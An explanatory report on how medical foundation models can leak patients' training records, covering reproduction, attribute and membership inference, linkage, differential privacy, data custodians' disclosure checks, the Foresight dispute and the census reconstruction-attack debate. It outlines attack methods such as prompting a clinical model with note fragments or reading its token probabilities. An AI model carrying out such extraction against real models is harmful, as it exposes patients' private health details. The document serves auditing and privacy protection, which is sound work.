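# Auditing Patient-Data Leakage from Medical Foundation Models

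## What can a medical model reveal about the patients it was trained on?

A medical foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to clinical work, often with real patients' records. Hospitals use these models to draft notes, summarize charts, suggest diagnoses and predict what may happen to a patient next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and can leave traces of individual records in them. Someone who queries the model may then recover part of a record or work out whose records were used to train it.

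Unlike a data breach, this kind of leakage doesn't require access to the database. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, concede that ordinary breaches are often an easier way to steal medical records. But a model can be sent to places where the hospital would never send its charts, and rules about handling data barely cover what a model may later output.

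### How patient records get into a model

Developers adapt a general model through continued pretraining and fine-tuning, often one after the other. In continued pretraining, they train the model further on raw medical text. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Developers made PMC-LLaMA, Meditron and Me-LLaMA this way from the general-purpose LLaMA family, according to *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025). In fine-tuning, developers train the model for a particular task on a smaller dataset, usually with the right answers attached. Li and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to help with diagnosis.

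Training raises the probability a model assigns to the exact words in each record, whether those words appear in thousands of charts or only one. Repetition raises that probability further, and clinical notes are very repetitive. Clinicians often copy a passage from a patient's last note into the next, so a model may be trained on the same private sentence many times.

What a model can reveal also depends on the kind of record it was trained on. Nora Whitfield, an invented patient, is 52, drives a school bus and has HIV. Her family practice holds fourteen notes on her, including one from March that says she broke her wrist falling off the stage at her daughter's wedding. If a language model is trained on those notes, its training data includes her name, her doctor's name and the wedding as well as her medical details. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni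 and colleagues, 2026) built such a model to attack, by continuing the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of small American family practices, or about fourteen notes per patient.

Other models are trained on coded records instead of text. These records list diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests in time order. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (EHR stands for electronic health record), Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) describe how software converts MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, into this form. The software pulls events from 12 tables, sorts them by time and translates drugs and diagnoses into standard codes. It replaces each measurement with its decile, so a blood count might become "fourth tenth from the bottom", and replaces the original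 timestamps with tokens that mark the gap between events. Nora's record becomes a string of codes for a fractured wrist, a gap of some weeks, a blood count and antiretroviral drugs. The model predicts the next event in the string much as a language model predicts the next word.

The model that Stibbe and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 4,509 tokens. None of them represents a name or a wedding, so the model cannot output either. A patient's sequence of codes may still be unique, though, and anyone who knows part of it can prompt the model to continue it. Some models take in both coded events and natural language, including Llemr, which *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) examines.

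### Four leaks

The most obvious leak is reproduction, in which the model prints the sentence about the stage and the wedding, word for word or nearly so. The attacker may not need to know anything about Nora, since they can ask the model for thousands of sample clinical notes. But a language model also writes convincing notes about people who do not exist, so the attacker needs some way to tell which are real. An attacker who already has the opening lines of Nora's note is much better placed, because they can enter those lines and let the model continue. Reproduction can also happen without an attacker. In one scenario that Tonekaboni and colleagues sketch in their 2026 paper, a clinician types "Follow up with cardiology" into one patient's discharge note, and autocomplete inserts another patient's name and telephone number.

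Attribute inference can reveal a fact about a patient even when the model copies no text from her record. Suppose a relative of Nora's finds an appointment reminder with her name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and the address of the practice. The relative enters these as the heading of a clinical note, and the model writes a note that mentions antiretroviral drugs. No sentence in it matches her chart, but the note still discloses that she has HIV. Ronaghi and colleagues call this semantic leakage, as opposed to verbatim leakage. They rank attackers by prior knowledge, starting with public facts such as age, sex, occupation and number of children, then a name, a partial list of medications, the contents of an appointment reminder and, at the highest level, a fragment of the latest note.

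A membership inference attack reveals only whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. The attacker usually needs to have part of that record already, because the attack consists of showing it to the model and checking whether the model responds as it does to material from its training. Membership can still reveal something sensitive if the patients in the training set have a condition in common. For example, if a developer trained the model only on patients of an HIV clinic, an attacker who starts with only a few routine blood results may learn that the patient has HIV.

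Linkage uses outside knowledge, which can be quite ordinary, to attach a name to output that has none. Suppose a model prints a note about a 52-year-old bus driver on antiretrovirals who fell off a stage at a wedding. Most readers wouldn't know who she is, but a wedding guest could recognize her. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes how voter registration records were enough to identify the governor of Massachusetts in a set of "anonymized" medical records. It also gives a case in which the attacker learns about a patient without finding the right record. An urgent care center's list for one day may contain only a handful of diagnoses, so a person who saw a neighbor go in that day can narrow down what the neighbor has.

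In practice, different kinds of leak can combine to harm the same patient. A reproduced note does little harm until somebody confirms that it is real, which may take membership inference, and links it to a person. It is still right to test for data reconstruction and membership inference separately, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists them as separate classes of attack.

How much an attacker must already know about a patient matters as much as what the model reveals. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who works on these audits at MIT, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that an attack poses very little risk if it requires the dates and values of a dozen of the patient's laboratory tests. Anyone who has those already has access to the patient's chart.

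### Memorization and generalization

A model can state a true, private fact about Nora without having memorized anything about her. If the prompt lists her antiretroviral drugs, any competent model will conclude that she has HIV, as any doctor would.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025), the MIT-led study behind Ghassemi's remark, uses tuberculosis to show the difference between generalization and memorization. A model that suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough is generalizing from a pattern it learned from many patients, which is what a hospital wants. Suppose it also suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and a sore knee, because that person was in the training data and had the disease. Nothing in the prompt supports that answer, so the model has memorized a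 detail of one patient's record.

It is hard to tell from a single output whether a model memorized a patient's data or guessed from the prompt, even when the output is accurate. When Stibbe and colleagues gave their model more of a patient's history, it predicted the next stretch of codes better, both for patients in the training data and for patients it had never seen. The useful evidence is the difference in performance between those groups, which Ronaghi and colleagues designed their test to measure. For each sensitive diagnosis, they assemble 400 patients with and without the diagnosis, half of them in the training data, and match them on age, sex and number of notes. They also remove drugs that would give the diagnosis away. If the model does no better on the patients it was trained on, it was probably guessing from the prompt.

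Li and colleagues sort memorization into three kinds: beneficial (a clinical guideline recalled correctly), uninformative (boilerplate, such as a website's standard disclaimer) and harmful (a patient's details). An audit that counts copied words without checking their content will mix the three together.

### Three levels of access

How much an outsider can try depends on what the developer exposes.

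At the narrowest level of access, an outsider sees only the text the model generates, or only codes if it is a coded model. They can still estimate the probability that the model assigns to "HIV" by sending the same prompt a thousand times and counting how often the term appears. The developer can slow this down by limiting the number of queries, and can check the logs for it.

Some interfaces also return output probabilities, the numbers the model uses to pick each token. These make membership inference much easier because the attacker doesn't have to guess from samples. The attacker submits Nora's note and reads the probability the model assigned to each token in it. Text from the training data tends to score higher than similar text from elsewhere.

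At the widest level of access, the outsider has the model's weights on their own machine. They can compute the probability the model assigns to any text, inspect its internal representations, train it further, and remove any filter the developer placed on its answers. They face no query limits, and the developer sees no logs.

Released weights also cannot be recalled. A developer who discovers a leak in a hosted model can switch the model off or repair it for every user. Once people have downloaded the weights, taking the file off the website leaves their copies intact, and they can pass these on. If a patient later withdraws consent, her record has already shaped the weights in every copy. Before an open release, developers therefore have to test for all the attacks that people will invent afterwards, which is difficult.

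### What removing the identifiers does

The traditional safeguard comes before training. In the United States, the federal health-privacy law HIPAA covers protected health information. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the Department of Health and Human Services, defines this as information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. The information counts only if a health provider, insurer or similar body, or a contractor working for one, holds or transmits it. Nora's laboratory report qualifies, but her phone book entry does not, because it has no connection with her health. The average age of her insurer's members does not qualify either.

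HIPAA no longer restricts health data once it has been de-identified by one of two methods. Under Safe Harbor, the data holder removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most geographic detail below the state level, and all dates more exact than a year. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified person finds and documents that the risk of identification is "very small". HHS sets no number for "very small" and accepts that the remaining risk under both methods "is not zero".

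Nora's March note shows the weakness of de-identification. Safe Harbor requires removing her name, the town and the exact date. It does not list occupations or family events, so the bus, the stage and the wedding could well remain in the note alongside the mention of HIV. Software that strips identifiers from free text also misses some. De-identification therefore makes a model much less likely to print a name, but it does not rule out linkage, and it does nothing to prevent membership inference by someone who already has the record.

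### Differential privacy

Differential privacy instead concerns how much difference one person's data made. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) explains this with a smoker called Mary, whose insurance premiums go up after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. They would have gone up whether or not she was in the study, so she was harmed by the finding rather than by taking part. Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from taking part. This is the earlier tuberculosis contrast in mathematical form.

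Let K be a randomized procedure, such as training a model with random noise added. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible outputs. K is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, in every such case,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The condition holds whether Nora's data is added or removed. ε (epsilon) caps the factor by which her data can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε means a tighter cap. δ (delta) adds a small allowance that lets the cap fail in rare cases. Developers normally set it well below one divided by the number of people in the data. When δ is zero, the guarantee is "pure" differential privacy, the version that Dwork defines.

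Suppose that δ is zero and that, without Nora's records, there is a 1 percent chance that the trained model answers a certain prompt about her with "HIV". Adding her records can raise that chance to at most about 1.1 percent with ε = 0.1, and about 2.7 percent with ε = 1. With ε = 8, the maximum multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the chance could rise to almost 100 percent.

The same numbers bound membership inference. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) presents the definition as a limit on how far an attacker can reduce both false alarms and missed detections. At ε = 1, an attacker who accepts a 1 percent chance of flagging Nora when she is absent from the training data has at most a 2.7 percent chance of flagging her when she is present. This holds however much the attacker knows about her from other sources, and even if they have the model's weights.

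The definition describes the training procedure, so nobody can confirm that it was met by looking at a finished model. Somebody also has to decide what counts as one person's data, a choice NIST calls the *unit of privacy*. If the unit is a single note, the formula caps the influence of each of Nora's fourteen notes separately, and the cap on all fourteen together is much looser.

### What an audit can establish

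Most medical models come with no such guarantee, so they have to be tested for leakage. In an audit, someone attacks a model under stated assumptions about the attacker's access and prior knowledge, and measures what the attack reveals. An audit can find leakage but cannot prove that there is none, because a better attack may exist. It therefore gives a lower bound on leakage, whereas differential privacy gives an upper bound.

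Stibbe and colleagues gave their model short histories, each just long enough to single out one patient, and checked whether it went on to generate that patient's depression diagnosis. It did so no more reliably for patients in the training data than for others. They write that this "does not exclude memorisation", because the prompts deliberately contained little information and, in many records, the diagnosis comes so late that the model may have stopped generating before it got there.

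## How do data custodians decide what may leave a secure database?

Data custodians are organizations that hold confidential records and let researchers study them. They were deciding what was safe to publish long before anyone trained a model on those records. For example, if a researcher counts the HIV patients at each family practice in a county, the custodian has to make sure that nobody can identify a patient from the published counts. Statisticians call this disclosure control, and they designed most of its rules for tables.

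### Rules based on counting

The simplest rule sets a minimum count. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the US agency that runs Medicare, does not let people who use its data publish a cell (one number in a table) with a value from 1 to 10. A zero may appear. The agency also bars percentages and other figures from which a reader could calculate a hidden value, because hiding the small number is often not enough. This invented table counts patients with HIV at three practices:

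| Practice | Under 50 | 50 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's practice | 28 | hidden | 29 |
| Riverside | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Hillside | 19 | 14 | 33 |
| Total | 71 | 31 | 102 |

A reader can find the hidden number by subtracting 28 from 29, which gives 1. If the custodian hides the 28 as well, the reader can use the column instead, since 31 minus 16 minus 14 is also 1. The number becomes uncertain only when the custodian also hides both counts from a second practice, say Riverside. It could then be anything from 0 to 17, but the custodian has hidden four of the table's six counts to protect one. A count of one needs this protection because any other statistic about the same group, such as its average viral load, describes Nora alone. The custodian could instead add random noise to the counts, as the US Census Bureau did with its 2020 tables.

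A minimum count does not protect amounts. Suppose twelve patients at a practice take specialist drugs that cost $1,040,000 a year in total, and one of them, who has hemophilia, accounts for $1,000,000. Twelve is above the minimum, but the published total is within 4 percent of that patient's bill. A dominance rule blocks a total if the largest one or two contributors make up more than a set share of it.

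Files of individual records need another rule, since every row describes one person. A file is k-anonymous if at least k records share each combination of the details an outsider might know, such as age band, sex and district. With k set at 11, someone looking for Nora finds at least ten other records that fit her equally well, so the chance of picking the right one is at most 1 in 11, or about 0.09. The European Medicines Agency recommends the same 0.09 threshold for clinical-trial reports that drug companies anonymize for publication. This threshold is a convention, and meeting it does not guarantee privacy. If all eleven matching patients have HIV, an outsider can learn that Nora has it without identifying her record.

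### Rules and judgment

Fixed rules are quick to apply and treat every researcher alike, but custodians usually apply them to each output separately. Suppose a practice reports 12 patients with HIV in April and 13 in May, and only one new patient registered in between. Both counts meet the Medicare minimum, but comparing them reveals the new patient's diagnosis. Fixed rules can also block harmless outputs, such as a count of three broken wrists in a national table.

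The United Kingdom's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends a test that depends on judgment. The custodian imagines a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who starts with no knowledge of the patients but wants to identify one. The intruder will search the web, read local newspapers and ask around, but has no specialist hacking skills and will not break the law. Nora's March note might well fail this test if a wedding guest had posted a video of her fall. But the result depends on the intruder the custodian imagines, and a relative with an appointment reminder knows much more than the motivated intruder does.

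Trusted research environments use both rules and judgment. Many follow the Five Safes, a framework by the British economist Felix Ritchie in which a custodian considers the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs separately. *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), from DARE UK, a national program for research on sensitive data, describes the usual process. The custodian accepts only projects in the public interest and researchers trained in data governance. It gives them only the data their question requires, with direct identifiers replaced. The researchers work without internet access, cannot copy and paste anything out, and must keep other people from seeing their screens. Staff check each result before it leaves.

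Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, call this last check an airlock. Inside the database, the custodian knows who has access and what they can do, but if a result is published, the custodian has to consider anyone who might obtain it.

Human checkers cannot study every number with equal care, so they sort outputs by type. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that "safe statistics" need very little checking. Regression coefficients are the main example. Each one summarizes everybody in the data, and adding a patient changes all of them at once, so a reader cannot recover that patient by subtraction. "Unsafe statistics", such as frequency tables and survival curves, need a separate check each time. Even in these checks, people rely a good deal on experience, and Ritchie and colleagues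 admit that traditional guidance on what counts as disclosure is "very much of the 'we know it when we see it' kind".

### Why a trained model is hard to check

Ritchie and colleagues give several reasons why a trained model does not belong with safe statistics such as regressions, despite two similarities. Like a regression, a trained model consists of parameters, and retraining it with one more patient would change most of them.

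Machine-learning models are hard to check partly because of their size. A very large statistical model might have a hundred or so coefficients, while a machine-learning model can have millions, usually in a binary file that people cannot read. The checker has no table cells to count, and no single parameter represents an identifiable group of patients. DARE UK's researchers concluded that a person cannot tell by looking at a model whether it is disclosive.

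Some models also store patient records directly. A nearest-neighbor classifier diagnoses a new patient by finding the most similar earlier patients, so it has to keep their data. A support vector machine also keeps some of its training records. Ritchie and colleagues print the file of a toy model fitted to four observations, and the file contains all four.

Neural networks do not keep a list of records in this way, but they have enough parameters to fit unusual patients almost individually. Their purpose makes this more likely, because predicting well for a particular person takes more detail than describing a trend across a group. In Ritchie and colleagues' example, a statistician asks whether tall people are better at basketball, while a machine-learning developer asks how good a particular person will be.

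Deciding what counts as a disclosure is also harder. If a model reproduces a blurred copy of a scan, the copy differs from the original in every pixel, but the clinicians who treated an unusual tumor may still recognize it. A decision tree, which sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions, may end in hundreds of small groups, each made up of patients who had the same outcome. A checker would treat one such group in a table as a possible disclosure, but Ritchie and colleagues consider it unresolved whether any single group matters when there are so many.

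A checker also cannot review all of a model's output before release, as they can with a table, because the model will produce new output for prompts that users have not yet written.

Custodians therefore have to attack the model themselves, for instance with membership inference. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the best time is before release, because the training data is still in the environment and the custodian knows exactly whose records it contains. If the custodian later deletes the data, nobody can repeat the test.

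However, an attack gives a less definite answer than checking whether a cell contains eleven people. Brännvall and colleagues imagine a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Among 1,000 training records, one flag would be expected by chance, so a few more would not stand out. Such a test could miss leakage that affects several patients in every thousand.

### New checks for models

GRAIMATTER was the first thorough attempt in Britain to adapt disclosure control to trained models, and DARE UK published its recommendations in September 2022. They distinguish controls on what a model contains from controls on how people may query it after release. Under these recommendations, researchers and custodians should discuss the risk at the application stage, because by the end of the project it may be too late to choose a safer type of model. Deep-learning models, and models that store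 records, need extra protection, such as training on aggregated data or with differential privacy. If a custodian relies on query limits, an outside party should test whether they work.

GRAIMATTER also recommended that custodians permanently withhold some of the data from the researchers. The patients in that data can then serve as a comparison group whose records were not used to train the model, as in Ronaghi and colleagues' test.

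*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes software from this work, now called SACRO-ML, under its earlier name, AI-SDC. One part checks the type of model and the researcher's chosen settings before training. For instance, a decision tree has a setting for the smallest number of patients allowed in a group, which works much like a minimum cell count. The other part attacks the trained model in several ways and reports how well the attacks worked.

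Checks on settings take little effort and make the most sense where a setting is clearly linked to the number of patients behind a result, as in a decision tree. No setting in a large neural network has such a direct link, so the custodian has to rely more on the attacks, despite the limits just described.

The most recent British framework, RELEASE-AI, starts by sorting models the way checkers already sort statistics. Its *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) groups models by the kind of output they produce, so staff who meet an unfamiliar model only have to agree with the researchers on its group. If the model stores records, the custodian can require anonymized training data or let trusted users query the model without receiving it. For other groups, custodians can estimate the risk only by simulating attacks.

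*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the full framework in 28 statements across six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each statement has an assigned role, such as the researcher or the operator of the environment, and a priority of "must", "should" or "could", so a custodian with little money can see what to do first.

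Crespi-Boixader and colleagues propose tiers of disclosure checks based on how likely an attack is and how severe the resulting leak could be. By that logic, a model of HIV patients that anyone can download would need much closer scrutiny than a model of appointment times that only approved hospital staff can query. Tiers are more sensible than a single rule for all models because they put scarce expertise where a leak would do the most harm. But custodians have to judge how likely an attack is, and that likelihood can change after release.

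None of this gives custodians a threshold for models equivalent to the number eleven. Ritchie and colleagues wrote that custodians had no guidelines on where to draw the line between a disclosive model and a safe one. In November 2026, Brännvall and colleagues still listed how small the risk to one individual must be among the questions that measurement cannot settle.

### Refusing or releasing

Custodians differ on whether a model may leave at all. UK LLC is a national research environment that links volunteers in long-running health studies to their official records. Under its policy of May 21, 2026, researchers may use AI methods inside the environment, but they may not take any AI model out "under any circumstances". They also may not bring in a pretrained model, which rules out continued pretraining and fine-tuning of outside models. UK LLC says these rules partly reflect public concern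 about data security and unfair results. It expects to loosen at least the ban on bringing models in as the risks become clearer.

The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) at the University of Dundee, whose director at the time led GRAIMATTER, assesses each model instead. HIC's *Disclosure control of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning models* describes the procedure as of early 2025. Researchers fill in a triage form, ideally at the start of the project, and staff check the contracts, the ethics approvals and the training data. A technical expert then attacks the model with full access to its parameters and reports the risk that someone could recreate the source data. HIC bases its decision on the worst result from these attacks. It applies its export and import checks even when a model moves between two projects in its own environment, and it reserves the right to refuse.

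HIC's guidance sets no failing score, so a researcher cannot know in advance whether a model will pass. Findata, the Finnish authority for the reuse of health data, relies less on attacks. According to Brännvall and colleagues, applicants fill in a questionnaire about how they built the model and how people will use it, and only one of its many questions is about attack testing. The answers can help identify a low-risk model, but they do not measure leakage.

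Of these policies, only a ban like UK LLC's does not depend on the quality of a test. However, *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) points out that other scientists cannot reproduce a result if they cannot obtain the model behind it. A ban also prevents hospitals elsewhere from using the model to treat patients.

The campaign group medConfidential thinks these drawbacks are smaller than they look. Its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers can test a model inside the environment and then export what they learned from it. Its example is the British RECOVERY trial's finding that the drug dexamethasone helped certain patients with COVID-19, a single sentence that doctors could act on and other people could check.

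This is a good argument when the aim of the research is a finding about a treatment. It is weaker for models that hospitals want to use to draft notes or predict what will happen to a particular patient, because no short list of findings can replace the model. The realistic alternative to releasing the weights is then to keep the model in a controlled environment and let approved users send it queries, although the custodian still cannot take back answers that people already have.

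### Foresight

The best-known British dispute over a medical foundation model concerned permission to use patient data to train Foresight. The model predicts the next event in a patient's coded history, much like the one Stibbe and colleagues audited, but at national scale. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the training data as de-identified records of about 57 million people, from November 2018 to December 2023. Researchers trained the model inside NHS England's secure environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided the computing power but could not see the data or the model.

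This design was cautious by the usual standards of security. The team's slides for a talk, *UK AI 2025* (2025), state that both the model and its predictions would remain in the secure environment, and that the data was available only for research related to COVID-19.

That restriction led to the dispute. The data included records from general practitioners (GPs), which the NHS had collected for COVID-19 research. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it that these records were being used to train an AI model. NHS England then paused the project, as Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported on June 4. In the Five Safes framework, the doctors' complaint was about the project, so it would have stood even if the model had resisted every attack in SACRO-ML.

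In an October 2025 abstract published by HDR UK (2025), the national institute for health data research, the Foresight team wrote that NHS England had paused the team's access to the data during a governance review. The team had trained a model with 243 million parameters and designed tests of how well it predicted hospital admissions and deaths from COVID-19, but could not report the results.

The project was still paused in September 2026, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*. The group, a fierce critic of Foresight, accuses the researchers of using a COVID-19 project as cover for a general-purpose model. It also reports that a new government direction in 2026 authorized wider reuse of the GP data, so the original restriction may no longer be the main obstacle. In November it wrote that the team had still not submitted the project for approval.

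medConfidential quotes a paper that the team posted in August 2026, which says that the researchers had trained several versions and calculated some overall performance figures before they lost access. They had not yet asked to export even those figures, so NHS England's output checkers never had to make a decision about Foresight.

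## What did the census dispute over differential privacy show?

Disclosure checkers usually treat a table of counts as safer than the records behind it. The US Census Bureau tested that assumption by attacking its own tables from the 2010 census. The Bureau took the results as proof that the 2020 census needed differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change what is published. Several demographers and statisticians argued that the attack proved almost nothing.

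The two sides used many of the same numbers but disagreed about what a simulated attack must show to count as evidence of a leak. Anyone who audits a medical model has to settle the same question.

### From tables back to people

The Census Bureau has a legal duty to keep each person's answers confidential. In 2010 its main protection was swapping, which exchanged the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. The Bureau still considered the altered file too risky to publish in full, so it released only a tenth of the individual records and gave no location smaller than an area of 100,000 people. Yet it used the same file to publish tables for single census blocks, its smallest geographic areas, some of which have only one resident.

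*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* explains how Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) turned those tables back into a list of people. John Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist when it adopted differential privacy. The team used 34 sets of tables containing about 5 billion of the more than 150 billion statistics the Bureau had published.

In a very small block, anyone can do the reconstruction by hand. One table shows that a block in Yankton, South Dakota, has a single resident, who is White. A second gives the sex and age group of the block's White residents, so this person is a man aged 25 to 29. A third shows that he is not Hispanic, and no single table contains all of these details.

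Larger blocks need software. The unknowns are the numbers of residents of each type, where a type is a combination of sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Every published count is a sum of some of these unknowns, and the software looks for non-negative whole numbers that satisfy all the sums. For one block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, there is only one solution. It has 12 Black residents and four White residents, and the only man aged 67 to 69 is White.

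Nationwide, 46.6 percent of the reconstructed records matched a real census response on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. The figure was 91.9 percent when the team accepted a match on age group instead of exact age. The gap is large because the block tables mostly give adults' ages in groups, so the exact ages in the reconstruction were partly guesswork.

The reconstructed records have no names, so the team linked them to files that the Bureau had bought from four commercial providers between 2009 and 2011. These files listed names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. For each named person, the software searched for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, and assigned that record's race and ethnicity to the person. The team then checked the results against the confidential census responses, which a real attacker could not do.

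The team linked 166.1 million of the 286.7 million commercial records, or 57.9 percent. The person, race and ethnicity were all correct for 68.5 million of them, which is 23.9 percent of the commercial records and 41.2 percent of the links. Many of the failures occurred because the commercial files often listed a person as living in a different place than the census did.

The team therefore repeated the attack with names, blocks, sexes and ages taken from the census itself, to represent an attacker with accurate information. This time it linked 97.0 percent of 276 million people and was right about 75.5 percent of them. Some attackers could realistically have such information. For example, a business could run the attack on its own employees or customers, as Desfontaines points out in *Demystifying the US Census Bureau's reconstruction attack*.

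### How much of this was chance?

Before it published the full study, the Bureau released earlier versions of these figures, including an exact match rate of 46.48 percent for the reconstructed records. Abowd called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to Jessica Hullman's blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

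Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), two demographers at the University of Minnesota, made the most damaging reply in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. They objected that the Bureau had never checked how many matches random guessing would produce. They created 10,000 imaginary blocks of realistic sizes and filled them with people drawn at random from the national distribution of age and sex. They then drew 10,000 new combinations of age and sex, such as "female, 34", looked for each one in every block, and found a match 52.6 percent of the time.

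Race and ethnicity are also easy to guess, because many American blocks are fairly uniform. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block is correct for 77.8 percent of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9 percent for guessing without any reconstruction, which is not far below the Bureau's 46.48 percent.

Two patterns in the Bureau's results supported this explanation. Large blocks had about three times the match rate of small ones, although reconstruction should work best where there are few people. A large block is more likely to contain someone of a given age and sex, such as a woman of 34. The Bureau had also tested an extreme form of swapping, in which it moved half of all households to another block, and the match rate fell only from 44.6 to 42.7 percent. Ruggles and Van Riper argued that this small drop meant most of the matches did not reflect information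 about particular people.

Their simulation overstated the success of random guessing because it let any number of guesses match the same resident, whereas Abowd and colleagues allowed each real person to match only once. But the later study confirmed their central point. With the commercial data, an attacker who ignored the reconstruction and guessed each block's most common race and ethnicity was right for 45.9 percent of the links, compared with 41.2 percent for the full attack. Abowd and colleagues accept that national rates are "difficult to interpret" as evidence of a breach.

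Francis calls this kind of guess a "non-attack" in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*. The Bureau publishes the racial makeup of blocks so that people can learn it, and a reader who uses it to guess a resident's race is using the census as intended.

### Does a matching record identify anyone?

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) pointed out in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* that many lists of people can produce the same table, so an attacker who finds one list may have the wrong one and be unable to tell. The early descriptions of the Bureau's attack gave no limit on how wrong its reconstruction could be.

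Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating that limit. For each block, they worked out the largest share of records that could differ between any two lists that fit the tables. In 70 percent of blocks, where 97 million people live, that share was zero, so only one list is possible. Nationwide, at most 20.1 percent of records could differ. An outsider can do the same calculation from public tables and learn which blocks have only one possible list. This answers the objection well, at least for the few characteristics in the study and with ages in groups.

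Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also imagine a block of ten men, all aged 44, White and not Hispanic. An attacker gets their names from a commercial file and assigns the ten reconstructed records to them at random. The Bureau's procedure would confirm all ten as reidentified, because any assignment gives every man the correct race, even though the attacker cannot tell which record belongs to which man. In *Escalation of Commitment*, Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) calculate that only 17.4 percent of Americans are unique in their block by sex and age group, and they regard matches for everyone else as unprovable.

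An attacker can learn a man's race without knowing which of ten identical records is his. Similarly, an attacker who knows that a patient is in a group of eleven who all have HIV learns that patient's diagnosis. It is more useful to ask whether the attacker could have reached the same conclusion without the man's census form. In this block, the other nine men's forms would have been enough.

The critics also pointed out that the attacker can recover only the swapped file, because the Bureau used that file, not the original answers, to produce its tables. How much this matters depends on how much the Bureau swapped. With ages in groups, the swapped file matched the original for 96.4 percent of people overall, but for only 74.0 percent in blocks with fewer than ten residents. Swapping therefore gave real protection in the smallest blocks and very little elsewhere.

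Finally, *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, finds "not a single documented case" of anyone outside the Bureau revealing an identified person's answers from decennial census data. After so many decades, this is decent evidence that such attacks were rare, though someone who carried one out privately would have little reason to announce it. Ruggles and Van Riper add that few people would bother, because age, sex and race are often easy to find elsewhere.

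Abowd and colleagues reply that race was only an example, and that the same method could expose a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or an older person living alone. These leaks would be much more serious, but the Bureau has not demonstrated them. Muralidhar and Ruggles note that the Bureau never published a reconstruction that included household relationships, and that the tables give far fewer combinations for relationships than for age and race.

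### People unlike their neighbors

The Bureau's best evidence concerns people for whom the obvious guess is wrong. Abowd and colleagues, like Dwork in the case of the smoker Mary, do not count a conclusion as a leak if it would hold without the person's own data. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, for example, 96.7 percent of residents identified as White alone in 2020, so a guess that a particular resident is White will probably be right whether or not she returned her form.

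In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, always guessing "White" is right for 90 percent of the residents but wrong for the Asian resident. If an attacker guesses correctly for that resident because the tables include their answers, the tables have leaked that person's race.

To measure this, the team selected people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block. It kept only those who were unique by sex and age group and lived in blocks where just one list fits the tables. The White man aged 67 to 69 in the mostly Black Alabama block is one of them. The table gives the percentage of linked people whose race and ethnicity each method got right:

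| Method | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, accurate data | Unlike their neighbors, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction attack | 41.2 | 77.9 | 95.2 |
| Guess the block's most common answer | 45.9 | 76.6 | 2.5 |
| Guess at random, in proportion to the block's answers | 39.9 | 66.3 | 20.2 |

Across the whole population, the attack is about as accurate as the best simple guess. But for people unlike their neighbors, the attack is right 19 times in 20 and the simple guess is almost always wrong, a difference that chance cannot explain.

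However, the group contains only about 3.4 million people. The attack linked 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million, less than 1 percent of the population. The 95 percent rate also assumes that the attacker already has each person's correct block, sex and age. The rate was almost the same in the commercial data, but only because the team limited that comparison to people whom the commercial files placed in the correct block. A real attacker would not know which addresses were out of date.

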